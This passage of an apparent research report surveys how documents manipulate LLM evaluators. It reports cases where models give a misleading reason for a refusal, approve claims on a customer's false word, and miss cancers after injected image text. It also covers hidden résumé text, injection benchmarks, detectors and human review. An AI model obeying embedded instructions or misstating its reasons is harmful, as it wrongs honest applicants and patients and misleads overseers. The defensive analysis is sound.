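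*How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) examined whether companies did this, using 359,819 reports from 2003 to 2016. It used the SEC's download records to estimate how many machines would read each company's next report. An internet address counted as a machine if it downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in a day. Machine downloads grew from about 361,000 in 2003 (39% of all downloads) to 165 million in 2016 (78%).

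Companies with many machine readers tend to be large and heavily traded, so simply comparing them with other companies would prove little. The researchers therefore looked for a change after 2011, when Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context. It became the leading list for software of this kind. An older Harvard list, meant for ordinary English, counted routine accounting terms such as "liability" as negative. If companies were writing for machines, those with the most machine readers should have started avoiding the new list's words after 2011, with no similar change in their use of the Harvard words.

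Reports with many and few machine readers showed similar trends in negative wording until 2011 and then diverged. A company one standard deviation above the average in machine downloads (roughly the top sixth) cut its negative words by about one per thousand more than an average company did. The effect is small, since the typical report had 16 per thousand. The study is good evidence that companies adapt to automated readers, but it didn't measure whether the softer wording led investors or their software to judge companies more favourably.

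A company can adapt in this way without hiding or inventing anything. If it shuts a factory, it can report the "closure" or write that it has moved production to another site. Both may be true, but only the first contains a word from the list. A document check would find no mismatch, and an auditor would find no false figure. Cao and colleagues consider some adaptation harmless or even welcome, such as laying out tables so that software can process them. They worry more about companies adjusting their tone, because the software's designers then have to allow for writers who know how it works.

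The law seems to limit how far companies go. The abstract of the study's later, published version reports a stronger effect in firms that needed outside finance and in firms with less to fear from lawsuits. Machine readers may make a company's figures more reliable even if they make its prose less reliable. Cao, Liang and Moon argue in *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions* that managers could lose some of their freedom to shade the figures, because figures are easier to verify than tone.

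### Company reports in the age of LLMs

An LLM can work out that "moved production to another site" means a factory closed, so avoiding particular words should now achieve less. But Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some firms draft their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down bad news. The article doesn't name the firms or say how many there are, so it is much weaker evidence than the download study.

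The article also describes a class at the University of Chicago in which Bradford Levy's students try to get a more favourable response from a model without rewriting the content of a company's report. Other students then try to undo the bias. The exercise suggests that investors who expect such tactics can take steps against them, though the article gives no scores for either group.

A company can also withhold information from the model, and inspecting the company's documents cannot reveal what it left out. In *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, Bertomeu analyses what happens when investors rely on AI that sometimes makes things up. If a company withholds bad news, the AI may fill the gap with an invented answer, which makes investors less likely to notice the omission. Investors also give less weight to genuine news, because the AI might have invented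 that too, so the company gains less by publishing it. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, firms whose information investors were more likely to process with AI reduced their voluntary disclosures, as the theory predicts.

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, is considering cutting the required disclosures on executive pay and business risks, and the agency has complained that reports are too long. Levy thinks length matters less now that AI can read everything. Shorter reports would leave fewer places for a model to overlook bad news, but they might also omit some of it.

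### Loans and insurance claims

Mortgage lenders have begun using LLM agents to help loan officers, according to *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026). On its test of loan files, built from synthetic financial data, the best closed model scored 80.8% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrong answers. The models were also systematically biased in judging whether applicants with non-English names were foreign. Insurers may soon have similar tools. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes a prototype that processes claims files, mainly medical records.

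An applicant's prose can affect a language model's loan decision even when the finances are identical. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a 52-year-old dental hygienist with a credit score of 584 who wants to borrow $3,064. The model approved the loan when the application was in flawless English and refused it when the text contained frequent grammatical errors. The reason it gave for the refusal was the low credit score, which was the same in both versions. A loan officer who read only that explanation would have had no reason to suspect that grammar had affected the decision. One example can't establish how often this happens.

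Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Follow-Up Effect*, tested what happens when a customer claims to have something that is missing from the company's records. They used 130 invented requests, including insurance claims and bank requests, that the written rules clearly required the model to refuse because one item was missing. In one, an insurer had no proof that a customer owned the kitchen mixer and plates in the claim. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused to pay, but approved the claim after the customer said that a receipt was attached, although there was no attachment.

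The experiment included four smaller models, each run with and without a reasoning step before the answer. Without reasoning, one unsupported claim raised the rate of wrong approvals by 6 to 22 percentage points. Arguments, emotional appeals and insults that contained no new facts raised it by at most 3 points. Reasoning reduced the effect of the false claim in three of the four models.

GPT-6.1-Sol, a frontier model, approved none of the requests, but only 116 requests had a suitable false claim to test, so its true error rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. The researchers had also used GPT-6.1-Sol to help choose the cases, which probably favours it.

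A customer can falsely claim to have attached a receipt without hiding anything or pretending to be the operator. Some models accepted the customer's word over the company's records, even though the prompt labelled which statements came from each. Adding an instruction that stressed that everything the customer writes is unverified cut wrong approvals after an initial refusal to about 5% or less in three of the four model families. The same instruction made Haiku refuse some requests that the records supported, so an insurer that used it might treat honest customers worse.

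### Medical images and patient records

A patient's record may combine notes by several doctors, letters from other clinics, test results and messages from the patient. An LLM can summarise these quickly, but a summary that leaves out an allergy can injure the patient even if everyone who contributed to the record was honest. Patients have less reason to manipulate such a summary than applicants have to manipulate a résumé, because they usually benefit when the doctor knows the truth. Exceptions include a patient who wants a controlled drug or a clinic that wants its referral handled sooner.

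The first tests of prompt injection in medicine used images. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. Some of the images came with an injected instruction. The table shows how often each model failed to report the cancer.

| Model | Missed without injection | Missed with injection |
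|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These models are now obsolete, and they were poor at the task even when nobody interfered. Every image contained a cancer, so the test couldn't measure how often a model would report one in a healthy patient. Having a second copy of the model look for malicious content and correct the answer did not help for three of the four models.

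A more recent test had similar results with surgical video. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 clips. Most of the models were newer than those in the cancer study, though none was still current when the paper came out in July. Injected text reduced the average accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, from 80% to 45%, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini from 65% to 21%.

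The researchers also asked the models to describe the colour, flow, source and amount of any blood before deciding whether a patient was bleeding. When the video contained an injection, both the descriptions and the decisions became less accurate. A surgeon who checked the model's reasoning might therefore find that it supported the wrong answer, just as manipulated résumés led models to list qualifications the applicants didn't have.

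In both medical studies, the attacker is an outsider, such as a criminal who breaks into a hospital's network. Neither study involves a submitter who gains from the verdict or tests summaries of written records. The risk to those summaries is therefore an inference, but a fairly strong one, because the model still has to distinguish its instructions from other text.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65. Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot in six states called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which covers treatments such as steroid injections for back pain. DLA Piper's *CMS launches WISeR Model* (2026) explains that these treatments now need either approval in advance or a medical review before Medicare pays.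 Private companies do the reviews, and the government encourages them to use AI.

The doctor and the reviewer have opposite financial interests, and neither is paid for making the correct decision, which is what the patient needs. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden* (Yaver, 2026) observes that traditional Medicare pays for each service, which can encourage doctors to order too many. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the reviewing companies earn a share of the savings when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim.

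Two of the pilot's rules protect patients from wrongful refusals. A clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. But these rules don't stop a doctor from manipulating the model into approving a request. A recruiter usually reads the applications that a hiring model favors, whereas WISeR requires a clinician to read the requests that its model rejects, so a successful manipulation may well be what a person is least likely to read. The company still has a financial reason to look for manipulation, since it earns nothing from an approval.

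The known complaints are about refusals and delays. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes about 1,000 pages of official records, including reports of harm to patients, that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the government. In letters Hanson quotes, officials told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days when the limit was three. They also questioned the Washington contractor about its pattern of denials. The two contractors whose replies are public mostly blamed a rushed start.

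Patients in the pilot's six states received 15% fewer steroid injections in the first half of the year than trends elsewhere would predict, and nearly 20% fewer of the other treatments studied, according to Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Hannah Neprash, who led the research, said it doesn't yet show whether the care patients missed was wasteful or necessary. The research also doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because it compares states where doctors had to ask permission with states where they did not. Some doctors probably decided that asking wasn't worth the trouble.

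Georgetown University's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* notes that private Medicare plans already use AI when deciding whether to approve care in advance, and that patient groups accuse some plans of leaving the decision entirely to AI.

### Checking the submission against other records

A false income on a loan application is easier to catch than an invented skill on a résumé, because the tax authority or the borrower's employer has the true figure. Similarly, a company can compare an invoice with its own order and the warehouse's delivery record. These checks catch false evidence whether it is hidden or visible, and they don't require a model to recognise manipulation.

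The table lists records that an evaluator could use, together with the kind of evidence there is for each risk.

| Document | Evidence of the risk | Records from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Company report | Seen in use: companies changed their wording for machine readers. Reported in use: companies drafting for LLMs | Audited accounts, reports by customers and competitors |
| Loan application | Shown in a test: the quality of the English changed a decision | Credit report, tax record, employer |
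| Insurance claim | Shown in tests: unsupported claims led to wrong approvals | Shop, repairer, police report |
| Invoice | Inferred | Purchase order, delivery record |
| Medical image or video | Shown in tests: injected text caused wrong readings | A second scan, a laboratory result |
| Patient record, summarised for care | Inferred, partly from the image tests | Pharmacy, laboratory, the patient |
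| Request for medical payment | Inferred | Laboratory, pharmacy, other clinics |

The record has to come directly from its source, since a borrower could alter a bank statement before uploading it. Independent records are hardest to get for medical claims, because the doctor who requests payment usually wrote the notes that justify it.

The operator also has to make sure that the model can't override the record. In the test by Yao and colleagues, the insurer's file already recorded that there was no proof of ownership. An ordinary program could prevent an override by blocking approval of any claim without a receipt on file, whatever the model's output. This check works for a missing receipt, but not for questions of judgement. The model gave two different answers about the dental hygienist, whose credit score was the same both times.

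Fraud law is a stronger deterrent here than in hiring. In the United States, a knowingly false statement on a mortgage application is a federal crime, and a doctor who knowingly submits false claims to Medicare may have to repay three times the loss. These laws target deception, so they have little effect on a company that describes a factory closure accurately but gently. Similarly, auditors check the accounts but do not certify the tone of the text around them.

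Contractors also review Medicare claims after payment, which gives the government a second chance to recover money obtained through a manipulated request, though a patient whose cancer goes unreported may not get a second chance. In WISeR, clinicians could also compare a random sample of approved requests with records from laboratories, pharmacies and other clinics, to look for approvals that doctors shouldn't have obtained.

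## Whether better models and document checks can remove the weakness

An operator can defend an evaluator by improving the model, checking the document before the model reads it, or adding safeguards to the system that acts on the verdict. Most published figures concern the model, because developers have done most of their work there.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Chat models receive text in labelled slots called *roles*. The system role holds the operator's standing instructions, the user role holds what someone types into the chat, and the tool role holds material the model has fetched, such as a web page. Developers train models to give some roles priority over others. If a web page contains a command that conflicts with the operator's instructions, the model should ignore the command and carry on with its task.

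The training uses many conversations in which a lower-ranked message conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and it rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one. New attacks keep the training difficult as the model improves. When OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini this way, its score on conflicts between a developer and a user rose from 83% to 95%, while its score on conflicts between the system message and the developer stayed at 86%. The model did as well as before on science and mathematics tests, but its answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

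The ranking helps an evaluator only if the operator uses it. A teacher who pastes the marking criteria and an essay into one chat message gives both the same rank. A company that builds an evaluator can put the criteria in the system role and the document in the tool role, where instructions rank lowest. Even then, the ranking does not stop skills hidden in a résumé from affecting the result, because the model has to use the facts in low-ranked text to judge the résumé at all.

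### What the resistance figures measure

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resistance to injections typed directly into the chat and 97.13% for those in outside content, according to figures OpenAI published in October. A submitted document is outside content, so the second score applies, and it implies nearly 300 times as many failures as the first. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model.

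Anthropic's figures come from a test by the security firm Gray Swan that gives the attacker 15 attempts. According to The Decoder, the attacker's success rate was 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark.

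A newer model is not always safer. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on attacks that OpenAI already knew about, down from 99.8% for its predecessor. Anthropic used an attacker that adapts to the model, so the two companies' figures can't be compared directly.

The risk also depends on the number of attempts. In one of Anthropic's tests from February 2026, also reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. With 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would be practically certain to succeed. Some targets therefore seem to have resisted every attempt while others failed quickly, a difference that can't be seen in the average for single attempts. A job applicant may get only one attempt per vacancy, but applicants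 as a group get thousands and can tell one another what worked.

### Long documents

These tests mostly concern agents that take actions. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is closer to document evaluation, covering résumé screening, peer review, code review and email summaries. GPT-5 wrote 100 long documents for each task, and the researchers repeated the tests on real documents, including rejected papers from ICLR 2024. The documents run from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, whereas earlier benchmarks typically used a few hundred at most. An attack succeeded if the model marked a résumé's candidate as qualified or gave a paper 8 or 9 out of 9.

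With no attack, GPT-4.1 rated 5% of the candidates as qualified. Five simple attacks raised this to between 18% and 29%, and a sixth raised it to 98%. The sixth attack also succeeded in 61% of cases across the four tasks against GPT-5.6, a much newer model. Defences tested only on known attacks tend to look stronger than they are.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Injection typed into the chat | 0.01% |
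| GPT-6 Sol | Injection in outside content | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | LongPIBench, strongest simple attack | 61% (8% with no attack) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | LongPIBench, strongest simple attack | 98% (10% with no attack) |

The result for GPT-5.6 is also much worse than Li and colleagues' peer-review results would suggest. In their tests, a hidden command raised GPT-5.4's scores on at most 13% of papers. The two studies used different attacks, and the one on GPT-5.6 was the strongest of six. LongPIBench also tested GPT models with the document in the user role, which gives it more authority than a fetched web page would have, but putting it in the tool role did not stop the attack. The models were tested without the monitoring that a finished product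 may add.

LongPIBench's results for defences are harder to apply to current systems, because the researchers tested the defences only on Llama-3.1-8B, a small, older model. The three best defences had cut the attack success rate to 1% or less on three earlier benchmarks, but on LongPIBench attacks still succeeded against them in 91%, 78% and 45% of cases. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to document length. They write that they used the same attack on all the benchmarks, but their results show that attack succeeding in only about 65% of LongPIBench cases with no defence. Two of the three rates with defences are higher than that, so the LongPIBench figures in the comparison seem to come from a stronger attack, which would account for part of the gap.

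The most effective defence finds the suspicious passage and deletes it. Attacks still succeeded on 32% of résumés and 56% of papers. The defence's first step also flagged 99% of honest résumés and every honest paper, so it would look for text to delete in almost every document. The attacker's preferred verdict became no more common on honest documents, but that doesn't show whether honest applicants lost relevant text.

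Simpler defences, such as marking off the document or repeating the instructions after it, made almost no difference to Llama. But clearly marking off the document worked well on some of the newer open models that Roy and colleagues tested. How well a defence works evidently depends on the model and the attack, so an operator has to test it on the model it will run.

### Comparing the page with the text

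A detector that reads only the extracted text can't identify hidden evidence, however good it is. Suppose two applicants' files yield exactly the same text, including a line about five years' experience in a hospital pharmacy. One applicant printed the line visibly on the page and the other hid it. Because the detector receives identical inputs, it has to flag both applicants or neither, so it will be wrong about one of them. More training won't help, because the only difference is in how the page looks, which isn't part of the detector's input.

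Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 of the hireEZ résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed hidden text. Two found 5 and 7 of the 100, and around half of their alarms were false. The third found 87, but it flagged more than 9,000 résumés, so fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first two detectors, which are designed to find commands. Only about one in ten hidden injections in this set contained a command, so even a perfect command detector would have found about ten. But general detectors also did badly on LongPIBench, where every attack contained a command. Of nine detectors tried on résumés, two missed every attack and three flagged at least 99% of honest résumés. The better ones either missed more than 40% of the attacks or flagged more than a third of the honest résumés.

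The two document checks that Zhang and colleagues built for hireEZ use the page as well as the text. The table shows how they performed. "Known cases" are the estimated manipulations that at least one check found, so the percentages in that row would be lower if neither check found some of the manipulations.

| | Rule-based check | Image-based check |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that were right | 86.1% | 92.7% |
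| Share of known cases found | 94% | 77% |
| Average time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.82 seconds |
| Cost for about 200,000 résumés | $20 | $2,680 |

The rule-based check takes little computation because it sends only about 2% of résumés to a language model, which reads just the suspicious excerpt. In the image-based check, a model reads every résumé in full.

An operator could run the expensive image-based check only on résumés that the cheap check has flagged. For 200,000 résumés, about 2,000 would need the image-based check, which would cost around $27 and bring the total for both checks to less than $50. Hand inspection confirmed all 100 of the sampled résumés that both checks had flagged, so agreement between them is strong evidence that a flag is correct. A person would need to review the roughly one-third of the cheap check's flags that the image-based check didn't confirm. This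 approach would miss the 41 cases that only the image-based check found.

Document checks work equally well whichever model evaluates the document, but the operator still has to decide what to do with the text they find. The Brazilian judicial council's design sets the text aside for a person to examine. An employer could avoid this decision by giving the evaluator only text recognised from an image of the page, though recognition errors would affect some honest applicants.

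If an applicant lies about a degree or writes a command in visible text, the page and the extracted text will match, so the document will pass a document check that compares them.

### Designing the system around the model

Operators can also change what the model sees and what its verdict can affect. Reasoning supports the measures below more than experiments do.

*Extracting fixed fields* means that a model first copies specified items from the résumé, such as degrees, employers, dates and licences, into a form. A program or a second model then judges the form without seeing the résumé. The form has no field for a command to rate the applicant highly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is already one reason applicants prefer hidden skills to commands, but they didn't test the idea. Hidden skills would still be copied into the form, so the operator would still need a document check first.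 A command could also mislead the model that does the copying, and a free-text field, such as "main achievements", would carry the applicant's wording to the judge. The method doesn't work for essays and legal arguments, because they don't fit into a form.

*Requiring evidence* means the model must quote the passage that supports each point it awards. A program then searches the visible text for the quotation and cancels the point if it finds no match. This could catch errors like those in the test by Roy and colleagues, where manipulated models recorded missing qualifications as present. But a matching quotation doesn't prove that the passage is true or deserves the points. The program also wouldn't detect that the model had left out a passage it should have mentioned.

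Employers can also *check facts at their source*, as lenders can with a borrower's income. A university can confirm a degree, and a regulator can confirm a nursing licence. But these checks take time and may need the applicant's consent, so most employers would make them only for finalists. By then, an honest applicant may have lost a place on the shortlist to someone with an invented degree.

Limiting how much a model's verdict can affect the outcome doesn't require anyone to recognise manipulation. Suppose a scholarship fund awards 40 points for a supervised test, 40 for marks obtained directly from the school and 20 for a model's assessment of a personal statement. An applicant who gained complete control of the model could get at most 20 points from it, whatever the attack, including attacks nobody has invented yet. However, 20 points may be enough to overtake dozens of other applicants,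 and the fund also benefits less from the model if it judges well.

### Praise that anyone can see

Defences against hidden text don't stop empty self-promotion. Suppose a teacher's application describes her as exceptionally gifted. The description isn't a command, so a model trained to follow some instructions over others has nothing to refuse. It appears both on the page and in the extracted text, so a check that compares the two finds no mismatch. The operator can't look it up anywhere, and it may well be true. A filter that deleted such descriptions would mostly delete the words of honest applicants.

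Better models might be less affected by praise in the documents they judge. Baxi and colleagues tested two models and found that praise had much less effect on one than on the other, so susceptibility varies between models. Developers could train a model on pairs of documents that differ only in their praise and reward it for giving both the same score. An operator could use similar pairs to measure how much praise affects its own evaluator. Such a test would be especially worthwhile in peer review, where models already tend to give generous reviews.

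Developers should take this only so far, because enthusiastic language sometimes carries information, as when a referee who rarely praises anyone calls a student outstanding. Replacing prose with fixed fields would remove the problem, but operators want the model to judge the prose. The points limit in the scholarship example also applies to praise, because it holds however the applicant impressed the model.

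### One million submissions

Suppose evaluators resist 99% of manipulation attempts and process one million submissions, 1% of which contain one, roughly the rate found in résumés. Of those 10,000 attempts, 100 succeed. If the evaluators also misjudge 2% of the 990,000 honest submissions through ordinary error, they produce another 19,800 wrong verdicts, and the 100 successful manipulations look minor by comparison.

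This calculation treats each success as a matter of luck. But a 99% resistance rate could also mean that 99 tricks in 100 never work and one always does. The first round would still produce about 100 successes. If half the manipulators then copied the trick that worked, the next round would produce about 5,000, and no one could have predicted the increase from the measured resistance rate. This is why a low average success rate does not reassure Willison.

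The calculation also applies the 99% to every kind of manipulation, but the developers' figures cover only commands. At the proportions found in the hireEZ résumés, only about 700 of the 10,000 attempts would contain a command, and seven of those would succeed. The other 9,300 would hide evidence. At the success rates of 7% to 46% that Mu and colleagues found with most models, between 650 and 4,300 of these would succeed.

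A document check that found 94% of the hidden evidence would reduce those successes to between about 40 and 260. Checking a million files would cost around $100. At hireEZ's error rate, though, the check would also flag about 1,800 honest submissions. An operator that rejected every flagged document would wrong more honest people than the number of manipulators who still succeeded. It could avoid this by ignoring the hidden text and judging the rest of the document.

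### What would settle the dispute

For commands, the evidence increasingly supports the developers' view that prompt injection is a manageable security problem. Claude Opus 5, with its safeguards on, had no failures in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.3%. That may be good enough for many uses, but it isn't the complete protection that Willison wants.

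LongPIBench supports at least the advice that people who think the flaw is built in give to operators. One simple attack succeeded against GPT-5.6 in most cases, so buying a recent model is not enough. David C's recommendation to constrain the system with ordinary software remains sound, because a limit on points or payments still holds when the model fails. OpenAI gives similar advice about agents, so the two sides disagree less about what to do than about what to expect from the next model.

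Both sides have concentrated on commands, but hidden evidence is far more common in résumés, and a $20 document check would catch most of it. Operators who can afford only one improvement to résumé screening should probably choose the check.

A test could settle the remaining dispute if it used a finished evaluator, with its current model and all its safeguards, and real documents from a past hiring round or examination. Attackers who knew how the system worked would have several weeks to find text that reliably improved its verdicts, with a prize for success. The organisers would add the winning text to documents the attackers had never seen, then compare how many of the altered and unaltered copies qualified for an interview or a pass. Anthropic has already run a similar contest for attackers, lasting one week, on its own models, according to VentureBeat.

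The developer would then repair the system and the attackers would try again. If the flaw is built in, they should find another reliable trick in each round with about the same effort, whereas a manageable flaw should take longer to exploit each time, until the prize is no longer worth the work. The organisers should count attacks that use commands, hidden evidence and visible praise separately, and record how many honest documents the defences flag or mark down. To show with 95% confidence that a particular attack succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts, they would need about 3,000 trials with no successes.

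## Whether human review catches what the model misses

No defence stops every manipulated document, so most operators also rely on human reviewers to catch the rest. Which manipulations reviewers can catch depends first on what they read.

### Three arrangements

In *full reading*, a person reads every document and judges it. In *verdict-only review*, the person reads the model's score or summary for every document but rarely opens the document. In *forwarded-only review*, the person reads in full only the documents the model forwards.

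Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for one job. A model ranks them and forwards the top 50 to a recruiter, who picks ten people to interview. One applicant, who would otherwise have ranked 400th, hides a list of skills in the file and ranks tenth. The applicants who would have ranked 10th to 399th each drop one place, so the one who would have been 50th is now 51st and is not forwarded.

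The recruiter reads the 50 résumés and rejects the cheat's, because its visible text contains nothing relevant. Human review has worked in the sense that the cheat gains nothing. But the applicant the cheat pushed into 51st place is still among the 950 whom nobody reads. If the recruiter ignores the order within the 50, that applicant has lost about a one-in-five chance of an interview.

The table compares the arrangements, assuming that a résumé takes a minute to read and a summary ten seconds.

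| Arrangement | What the recruiter reads | Time | The cheat in tenth place | The honest applicant in 51st place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reading | 1,000 résumés | About 17 hours | Probably fails on the visible page | Gets a fair reading |
| Verdict-only review | 1,000 summaries | About 3 hours | May pass, because the summary can repeat the hidden skills | Appears one place too low, with no sign of why |
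| Forwarded-only review | 50 résumés | 50 minutes | Probably fails on the visible page | Goes unread |

A recruiter who recognised that an applicant had used hidden text to manipulate the model could ask for the next résumé on the list, which would be from the applicant who was displaced. But hidden text doesn't show on the page, so the recruiter is more likely to assume the model made an ordinary mistake in forwarding a weak résumé, and move on. An employer can avoid this problem by replacing every forwarded résumé that turns out to be unqualified, whatever the reason it was forwarded.

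Reading past the cut-off would also help, because applicants displaced by cheats end up just below it. If four manipulated résumés reach the top 50, the four applicants they push out are in places 51 to 54, so a recruiter who read the next 50 résumés would see them all. A random sample of 50 from the 950 rejected résumés would have only about a 5% chance of including any given one of them. The random sample is better for finding honest applicants whom the model badly misjudged, since they could be anywhere in the 950.

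Having a person read every document in full is safest, but operators adopted models to avoid doing that. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), companies now get nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022.

### Whether people correct a model's advice

A person who reads the whole document may still follow the model's verdict if it is on the screen. In a University of Washington experiment (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025, *No Thoughts Just AI*), 528 people in the United States chose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Participants saw five résumés at a time and had four minutes to pick three for interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants made one set of choices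 without AI and three with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had set the level of racial bias in those recommendations in advance.

Participants had to choose three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate chose two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often participants chose a majority of White candidates for the better-paid jobs.

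| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the AI's moderate biases almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. Thinking its recommendations were poor did not reliably protect them. Among participants who said so, severe bias against White candidates still cut the chance of a White majority by 44.6%. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, though the researchers measured it with a single survey question.

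However, the design made the advice unusually easy to follow. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants could use the recommendation to break the tie without choosing a worse candidate. The AI never recommended the unqualified résumé, so the experiment didn't measure how often people would follow a model towards a clearly worse candidate, which is what successful manipulation usually requires. Participants chose the unqualified résumé in 15% of trials, which the researchers discarded, so some of these paid volunteers were not reading closely. A recruiter who has to work with the person hired may take more care.

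Whether people correct a model's mistakes seems to depend a good deal on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they held a favourable view of AI. In screening software, accepting a ranking may take no work, while disagreeing with it means opening files. Reluctance to do extra work can also make people ignore AI advice. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment at ICLR that offered AI feedback on about 20,000 reviews. Acting on the feedback meant more work, and only 27% of the reviewers updated their reviews.

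Evidence from medicine is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. Doctors tend to do better with an unbiased AI than alone, but in a 2026 randomised trial, doctors working with an AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. If doctors add little even when the AI's recommendations are sound, their review may not be much protection against corrupted ones.

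Human factors researchers study how people work with machines. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that they call following wrong advice an *error of commission* and missing a problem that the machine did not flag an *error of omission*. In the hiring example, interviewing the cheat would be an error of commission, and not reading the displaced applicant's application is an error of omission. *Trusting the Tool* also reports that asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Explanations also reduce it if they make the output easy to verify, but otherwise they can make people rely on the output more.

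### How far these results carry over

These experiments all tested error or bias. None tested a document written to deceive the model, and none involved a judge or a teacher marking an essay. Human reviewers might find manipulation easier or harder to catch than bias, depending on the kind of manipulation.

When a document contains hidden text, a careful reader has evidence that Wilson's participants lacked. If the model's summary cites ten years of nursing experience and the visible résumé contains none, the reader can see that something is wrong. A person who reads only the summary lacks this evidence, and the models that Roy and colleagues tested gave false reasons for the decisions that manipulation had changed.

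Visible praise is harder to catch, because the reader sees the same flattering sentence as the model and may be influenced by it too. Independent judgment still helps if the praise influences the reader less. Manipulation by one applicant is also harder to notice than bias. An employer can see over a year that its model favors one group, but one applicant's manipulation produces only one odd result. At the rates found in résumés, the reviewer would see about 99 honest files for each manipulated one.

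ICML's trap is the closest we have to direct evidence. In it, 506 reviewers submitted text that a hidden instruction had altered. But they had already broken a rule by using a chatbot, so they were probably less careful than most, and we don't know how often a conscientious reviewer would submit altered text.

### When supervision becomes a formality

Brazil's Conselho Nacional de Justiça warns that supervision may become a formality, a warning that applies especially to courts with heavy caseloads. To prevent this, the council wants reviewers to see the sources the system used, the passages that looked suspicious, a record of what the system did and a clear indication of where its output was uncertain.

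Suppose a court official has 80 summaries to approve in a day and five minutes for each. If a summary has no references, the official can check it only by reading the file, which may take an hour. The official doesn't have time to do that for every summary, so approves whatever reads well. If each statement links to a page and the software has set aside a suspicious passage on page 12, the official can check the doubtful points within five minutes, which fits the finding that explanations help when they make verification easy. The links don't help the official notice facts that the model left out.

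The council also wants training, because a reviewer who has never heard of hidden text won't know what an anomalous answer looks like. The employment lawyer Kevin Kim agrees in Mintz's podcast for employers, *The Risks of AI Prompt Injections in the Workplace*. He calls meaningful human review the most important safeguard but says it works only if employees know what to look for. He adds that some applicant-tracking systems strip a résumé's formatting, which makes hidden text visible to the recruiter. This improves review with little extra work, since the recruiter is already reading the résumé.

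Neither the council nor Kim reports a test of these measures. The council's explanation of why review fails is convincing, but nobody has shown that reviewers with sources and logs catch more manipulation than reviewers without them.

### What European law requires

Two European laws are relevant to human review, and how they apply depends on whether the human involvement is real. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions cover contracts, consent and decisions that other laws authorise. When an operator relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

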